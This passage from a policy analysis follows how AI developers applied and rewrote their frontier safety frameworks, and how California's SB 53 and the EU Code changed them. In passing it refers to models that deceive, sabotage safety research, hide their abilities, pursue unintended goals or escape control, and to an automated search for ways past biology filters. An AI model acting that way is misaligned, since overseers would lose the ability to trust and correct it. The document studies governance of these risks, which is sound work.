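The strongest evidence that the model was near CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant pathology specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, and because every team used the model, the estimate of time saved rests on the graders' opinion.

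In other tests, however, expert testers found that the model had trouble coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace most world-class experts, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team and materially improve its chances of success. In April the company had defined CB-2 as the ability to significantly help, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support. It would have been harder to conclude that the model fell short of CB-2 under that wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change in definition.

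Anthropic restricted the public version anyway. New filters would pass requests for advanced biology help from Fable 5 to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted researchers could apply for access to the full biological capabilities. These were substantial restrictions on a product the company wanted to sell, made in response to the risk that CB-2 describes. But the threshold hadn't formally triggered them, so Anthropic was free to decide how strict the filters should be and how long to keep them.

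Anthropic also acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were making this a priority, and rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. It released the model on that basis.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Companies' own thresholds were therefore only one reason the public sometimes couldn't use the most advanced models of 2026.

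Anthropic relaxed the filters on 7 August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This fits Anthropic's statement in June that it had made the filters broad to launch sooner and would make them more precise later. Starting with strict filters and then loosening them is sensible for a dangerous capability, but only Anthropic knows how many of the blocks it removed had stopped harmless requests.

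### When thresholds stop separating models

By the autumn of 2026, the CB-1 threshold no longer distinguished Anthropic's new models from one another. The company's model summaries, published on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), show how Anthropic applied its thresholds to four releases.

| Model | Released | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (new weapons) | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
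| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Broad, as for Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Broad, as for Fable 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Narrower, as for Opus 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Narrower, as for Opus 5 |

All four models have the same position on both thresholds, but two of them have much broader safeguards. Anthropic chose which models got these by comparing how good they were at developing new weapons. Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research, and Anthropic estimated that it was well below Opus 5.5. Matching safeguards to the level of danger is reasonable, and better than waiting for CB-2 before doing anything. But a reader who knew only the policy's two thresholds couldn't have predicted which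 models would get the broader safeguards.

To measure progress toward automated research, Anthropic built an internal test from real engineering problems that its staff had solved. It published an estimate that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%, and reported that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Outsiders can't run the test, and the 85% is Anthropic's own estimate, but readers can track the gap from one model to the next. They couldn't do that with a threshold described only in words.

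Outsiders can also dispute the conclusion. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again with a protected model for everyone and a less restricted one for verified organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the company's handling of the automated-research threshold and said readers were being "gaslit" about it (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Outsiders can make that accusation because Anthropic publishes its reasoning, but the framework provides no way to settle who is right.

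Anthropic has also released models after raising its overall estimate of risk. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The next month it released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all with the new rating.

### Two releases without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. During those weeks the public could use the model but had no published results to compare with the thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, about sixty UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

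The lawmakers had good reason to complain, but it is less certain that Google breached the pledge. Paragraph I of the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. In Paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency, but the paragraph sets no deadline, and the text does not mention model cards. Google could therefore publish late and still claim to have complied.

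The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for late disclosure, though, because it doesn't deter anyone who wants to misuse the model. If a label can postpone disclosure, the company effectively chooses when outsiders can start checking its work, and a warning would be most useful in the first weeks of public access.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the following month. Its framework was still a draft when the model came out. The final version has numerical limits, which should make xAI one of the easiest companies to check, but a limit is useful to outsiders only if they also have the score. Publishing a single figure on launch day would have taken very little work. The later card supplied some of the missing evidence, by which time people had been using the model for weeks.

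Google and xAI may have done all the necessary tests before these releases. Publishing a model card late is a failure of transparency because outsiders can't verify the company's conduct at the time of release, but it doesn't show that the model had crossed a threshold or that the company had skipped a safeguard.

### Early and later adopters

The table brings together the releases for which there is enough evidence to compare a company's conduct with its promises.

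| Company and model | Relevant promise | What the company did | Did the framework change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early adopters** | | | |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apply ASL-3 unless the model is clearly below the threshold | Applied it at launch | Yes, very probably |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No requirement to withhold the model | Limited access to selected partners | No, by its own account |
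| Anthropic, Fable 5 (June 2026) | Protections for CB-1 | Applied them and added broader biology filters | Yes, though some filters went beyond the threshold reached |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model | Rated it High as a precaution | Yes, probably |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Public transparency, with no deadline | Published the card about three weeks late | No visible sign |
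| **Later adopters** | | | |
| Amazon, Nova Premier (evaluated July 2025) | Assess every release against three thresholds | Published an assessment with outside reviews | It led to testing, but no reported change |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite (evaluated January 2026) | The same | Added radiological filters after an outside study | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 (July 2025) | A draft framework only | Published the card a month late | No visible sign |

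The early adopters have a better record overall, mostly because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google also adopted its framework early, but its conduct with Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more like xAI's than like theirs. Amazon adopted later and did better than Google or xAI. At least in this small group, the date of adoption doesn't predict a company's conduct very well.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a separate grade for the risk assessments that companies carried out on their flagship models, as opposed to those they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The four companies without a published framework all got an F. Companies with frameworks therefore seem to test more, and the early adopters test most. That doesn't prove that the frameworks are the reason, because a company that takes testing seriously is also more likely to write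 a framework.

The table covers five of the twelve companies with frameworks. The absence of Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic is not evidence that they skipped their tests or failed to publish the results.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they attracted attention when a company announced a precaution or critics noticed that something was missing. A company that quietly tested a model well and found nothing, or ignored a bad result, would be less likely to appear. Most of the evidence for good conduct comes from the companies' own documents. METR and Nemesys give Amazon's account some independent support, but Amazon chose them and published their findings in its own report.

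Companies with weaker models have also had fewer chances to fail than Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company's models are far below a threshold, its clean record is little evidence of what it would do with a more powerful model.

Even the favourable cases don't test the stopping rule, which is the hardest promise to keep. In each, the company either had safeguards ready or judged that the model didn't need more. None of the companies said it had delayed a finished model because its framework required safeguards that weren't ready. The rule is meant for that situation, and the pressure to release would be greatest if a competitor were about to launch a similar model.

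## How the frameworks were rewritten after publication

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Meta first published its framework after the Seoul summit. The other three companies wrote theirs before anyone asked them to, but they have been no more faithful to the pledge to pause, which is the hardest one to keep.

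The institute's summary adds that reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* repeated the claim as the panel's view of the industry. The detailed findings attribute it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Axios also notes that several panel members are known for their worries about advanced AI. Still, anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by comparing its versions.

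Changing a framework doesn't breach the Seoul commitments, as long as the company tells the public what it changed and why. The two things to judge in each revision are therefore whether the company now has to do less and whether it explained the change.

### xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and replaced it in August. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system that threatened a catastrophe. In August this became "may". The company also changed its thresholds and dropped external testing of its safeguards. Companies are entitled to rewrite drafts, but this draft was all that xAI had to show when the Seoul deadline passed. It therefore owed the public a reason for each change, above all for the one on external testing, because without such tests outsiders have only xAI's word that its safeguards work.

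Google DeepMind's move from version 2 to version 3, in September 2025, strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The company added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) to the risks it covers. It also made its thresholds less precise, introduced its marginal-risk clause and stopped naming the internal councils that oversee the process. The additions look like learning, since researchers had been worrying about both risks. Removing the names is harder to excuse, because a company can say which committee approves a release even when the science of AI risk is unsettled. If the company had reorganised its committees, it could have named the new ones.

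One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Those commitments were never very strict. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols. Version 3 does not contain even a loose promise to pause.

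AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI's April 2025 revision was clearly better than the earlier version, while a reviewer for the institute called it a rollback because OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Both can be right, because OpenAI wrote clearer rules for most situations but added an exception for when competition is fiercest. It also dropped the safety drills it had promised in the earlier version.

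Meta's second version, from April 2026, gives more detail on how its models could cause harm, adds provisions on loss of control and names the executives who approve releases. One reviewer thought it was weaker on pausing than before, and the index also criticises the framework for narrowing the risks it covers and not disclosing its thresholds. Meta had published fairly concrete threat scenarios in February 2025, so outsiders may now know less about what would lead it to withhold a release.

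### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's change matters most, because its promise was the most explicit and other companies had modelled their frameworks on it. Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build them faster than it could follow the safety procedures. It still described the policy in version 2.2, from May 2025, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

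*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analysis by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic widened an exception that its safety framework had always contained. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it replaced this with a broader footnote on competitors, which version 2.2 also contains.

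Anthropic had also made smaller changes, which it recorded in a public list. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and admitted several shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The admission was unusually frank, given that nobody else had caught the shortfalls. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but the change also removed a deadline that the company had just missed.

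Anthropic made two revisions to its framework in 2025 shortly before it first needed its ASL-3 safeguards. In March it dropped a commitment that, by the time it had models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

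Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. This argument about the threat is reasonable, and outsiders can assess it. But they can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard on 22 May, which is the main question about a rule that changed the week before it applied.

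### What version 3.0 put in its place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole safety framework. The new version has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and another of what it thinks the entire industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Several of its former promises are now on that list.

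| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Equivalent temporary measures, or restrict the model and pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
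| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the two |
| Competitors | May lower safeguards if a rival is reckless | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Future plans | Safeguards for later levels, partly undefined | Public roadmap of goals |
| Reporting | Reports tied to capability tests | Risk Report every three to six months |

The pause remains in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to try hard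 to match any better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost, but says it won't necessarily delay for this.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from such a model, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic could therefore proceed without breaking any commitment in the appendix. Anthropic also thinks a close race with at least one careless competitor is likely, so its promises to delay cover situations it considers less likely.

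In return, outsiders get more information. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade itself on them in public and will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. Its record so far is good. By April 2026 it had launched several unconventional security research projects, as planned. In October, by its own assessment, it met a goal due in January 2027, to build an automated system that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as the paid participants in its bug bounty (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

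Risk Reports cover Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It also promises to admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given competitors' models. Anthropic had no such duty before, and honestly reporting a high risk would embarrass the company.

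An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete copy and publishes comments on it.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

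The old policy already had an exception for that situation, though. The argument explains why a company would want such an exception, but not why the exception had to become the rule. Williams and Freund give a better reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Relying on the exception would have similarly tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

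Anthropic gives three further reasons in the announcement. Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

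It also found the political climate hostile to regulation and believed it couldn't meet the highest security standards alone. For example, it cites a RAND report that describes Security Level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". RAND's assessment is a strong argument against promising Level 5. But version 3.0 also moves Level 4 to the industry list, and the quotation isn't evidence that Level 4 is unachievable.

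Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because a company that only wanted to look compliant would probably have taken that option, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

One change was awkwardly timed. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. But Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models before any had been found to cross it, so the public lost less than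 the removal alone would suggest.

### The argument over version 3.0

Much of the argument is about whether Anthropic had made a promise at all. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", and the policy had always allowed for amendments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collects evidence that Anthropic had made a promise. When a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

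Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, largely conceded the point. He thought much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Hubinger maintained that he had only described where the lines were and never claimed they couldn't move. That may be what he meant, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken it as a promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the Bletchley review, argued that Anthropic had used that impression to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He added that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

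Commentators agree more widely that Anthropic was right to be open about the change. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but became more positive as they studied the text. They see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break its word, but thinks that only "statements of intent" remain and that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment". Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thinks that people who break promises should face consequences. These positions are compatible, because a company can be right to withdraw a promise that it made too freely.

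They disagree more about what one company would achieve by pausing alone. Kaplan said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund accept that there is a collective action problem but point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. Publishing a Risk Report that rates the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment wouldn't have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

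Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote the Carnegie primer that explained if-then commitments to a wider audience. He now argues that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret the ones they make. Mowshowitz replies that everybody who would rather not be bound says this. He also notes that the anger at Anthropic was how the old policy was supposed to be enforced, since embarrassment was the only penalty for breaking it.

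Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its new reports. Anthropic can't have started the trend, because OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added one that September. Only Meta's revision came after Anthropic's. They may still be right about the next round of revisions, especially at companies that have never published anything like a Risk Report.

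Critics also said that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for a collective solution, and that Anthropic had not done enough by that standard. Anthropic has since done more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include independent testing, evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

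### Does it still satisfy paragraph IV?

Version 2.2 met the stopping rule in paragraph IV of the Seoul text fairly well, apart from the footnote on competitors.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a model's risk is high, argue that competitors' models pose much the same risk, obtain the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and proceed without violating the policy. Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge has no exception for a risk that other companies are also taking.

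Anthropic has two possible defences. Because each signatory sets its own thresholds, Anthropic could define intolerable risk by what its model adds to existing risk. Meta did something similar from the start. But Anthropic's own reports are supposed to state absolute risk separately, which makes that reading strained. Anthropic could also rely on the preamble, which lets companies change their approaches, but this seems to cover changing how a company keeps a commitment more naturally than dropping one.

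In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It accurately called this a clarification, since a company is always free to pause. But the new wording doesn't restore the stopping rule, because it leaves the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore does well on the Seoul duty to explain changes but badly on the duty to stop.

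### The revisions since, and the first real test

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, strengthening oversight in some ways and weakening it in others. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also cut the number of staff who must receive the full report from nearly everyone to at least 200, to protect sensitive information. Staff who can read the full report are one of the main checks on what Anthropic hides from the public, so the cut weakened that check, although 200 people is still a lot.

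Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological weapons on 26 May, two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and judged it to be below the new threshold. The threshold for automated research changed twice. Under version 3.0, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't count. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

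In November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

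This is much better scrutiny than any framework had received before, and METR was free to disagree in public. But METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had little chance to check METR's conclusions.

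On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, the most consequential one in its policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model didn't appear to have crossed the threshold. Zinner, who quotes the filing, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

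Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would probably have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to resist theft by states, or to pause if it couldn't. Under version 3.4, the finding leads to plans that don't require a pause: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that the company's models search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and reports on all of these with outside review.

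On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would nevertheless delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now argues for slowing down. He describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

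So Anthropic briefly did on its own roughly what it had said in February it couldn't promise to do. Supporters of version 3.0 can say that dropping the promise didn't make the company reckless. Critics can answer that if a unilateral delay was feasible in November, so was a narrower promise to delay in February. Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so. Six weeks is short by that standard, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. But a share price is a poor measure of how much ground a company loses by delaying, and in a race this fast it might lose a lot in six weeks.

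### Telling retreat from learning

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework requires less of the company than before, so the revision may be a retreat even if it was honest. It also reflects what Anthropic had learned about the ambiguity of thresholds. And it brings the text into line with what the company was going to do anyway, because Anthropic had concluded that it wouldn't keep the old promise in the circumstances it expected.

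The best place to start in judging a revision is the reason the company gives for it. If the company learned something about a danger or a test, it can describe the evidence, and others can dispute it. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in its account of insiders and jailbreaks. "Our competitors won't do it" may be true, but it is a fact about the market, not evidence about whether the model is safe. When a company changes "would" to "may", it probably hasn't learned anything new about AI.

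Learning should also make some rules stricter, as with Google DeepMind's new risk categories and Anthropic's reports on internal models. But all four companies have changed their stopping rules to give themselves more freedom. If they were only correcting honest mistakes, at least one of them might have found that its original rule was too lax.

Anthropic changed its insider rule, its research threshold and its biological threshold, each within weeks of a model that made the provision matter. The timing is informative, but it is easy to read too much into it, because a company may notice the flaws in a definition only when it has to apply it. A company could remove most of the suspicion about such a change by publishing how the model would have fared under both the old and new wording. This would show whether the change altered the decision, and it would take little extra work, since staff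 presumably make the comparison anyway.

The delay in training offers a similar opportunity. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic publishes the security standard it must meet before training starts, outsiders will be able to tell in January whether it waited until the safeguards were in place or only until the planned date.

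## What changed when the law required a framework

On 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 made the largest AI developers' safety frameworks legally binding. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice had been under a similar duty since August 2025. Most of these companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, so comparing the same companies before and after those dates gives some idea of how legal force changes a voluntary commitment.

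### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

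These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. It must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using models in-house. The Seoul commitments don't cover in-house use.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes information that people could get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same help. This rule is closer to the fixed comparisons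 in the early frameworks than to Meta's "uniquely enable" test, although each company still writes its own thresholds.

The law also sets deadlines that the Seoul text lacked. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's with Grok 4 would probably have broken it, provided the models were large enough. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have had trouble claiming that exemption for a model open to the public.

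SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons for changes but set no deadline. Under SB 53, a company can still loosen a promise before explaining why.

A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to misleading statements about compliance and to failures to publish a required document or report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum had been $10 million before late amendments, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

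SB 53 sets no standard for how precise a threshold must be. A company must describe its governance but need not name the people who decide, so Google DeepMind's reference to "the appropriate governance function" may well be lawful. The law also sets no point at which a company must stop developing or deploying a model.

### The European Code and the other state laws

The EU's AI Act applies its safety requirements to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^25 operations and deployed it in the EU. That threshold is a tenth of California's. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, explains that signing the Code of Practice is one way to comply. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in other ways and may receive more requests for information.

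The Code requires more of a framework than SB 53 does. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, or other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, and may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their security must also protect against insiders as well as outside thieves, and the exclusion for sophisticated insiders that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 may not meet this requirement.

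Signatories must also hire independent evaluators for new models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they can't find adequate experts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. Even with those exceptions, this duty is much firmer than the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

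However, signatories give the full framework to the EU AI Office, not to the public. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. New York's legislators also considered a ban on deploying high-risk models but removed it from the final text. Illinois's S.B. 315 goes further than both laws by requiring outside evaluation.

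| Date | What began or is due to begin |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Signatories' duties under the EU Code |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, including its fines |
| August 2026 | European Commission enforcement, as scheduled |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act |

### How the same companies responded

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI took a similar approach on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

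Having two documents lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine every time it falls short. But California may not be able to enforce the promises outsiders know best. The general promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, for example, was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 still bans materially misleading statements about how companies manage catastrophic risk, so a company that ignores its voluntary policy can't safely claim to follow it.

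| Company | Before the legal duties | After they began | Did the law cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Added a compliance framework, December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Added a governance framework, May 2026 | Yes, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Version 2 | Added manipulation and misalignment, September 2025 | Plausibly |
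| xAI | Draft | Final text, August 2025 | Plausibly |
| Meta | Version 1 | Added loss of control and named who approves releases, April 2026 | Plausibly |
| Microsoft | Version 1 | Revised, February 2026 | Unclear |
| Mistral | None | None published by mid-2026 | No visible effect |

Google DeepMind revised its framework a month after the Code's duties began, and the two risks it added closely match two of the four that the Code requires. This suggests that the Code influenced the revision, although the company might have added them anyway. But the same revision was weaker in other respects, and so was the final text xAI published in the month the duties began. The laws may have helped broaden these frameworks, but they didn't prevent companies from weakening individual promises.

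### The signatories that still had nothing to show

By mid-2026, the laws had not visibly affected the eight signatories without a published framework. All twelve existing frameworks had first appeared, at least in draft, before either set of duties began, so the laws put more pressure on companies that had already published one.

SB 53's narrow scope is one likely reason. CSIS notes that public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That would limit the law to xAI and OpenAI. The count is probably too low, because outsiders have to estimate how much computing power companies use, and Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too. But a small developer without a framework could easily fall outside the law.

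European law is more likely to affect Mistral, which signed the Code. If one of its models is powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter, Mistral may have written its first framework because the law required it, though the public can't read it. That framework could be more useful than a published one that nobody enforces, because the AI Office can question Mistral about it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

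The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. For models with that rating, the framework required safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

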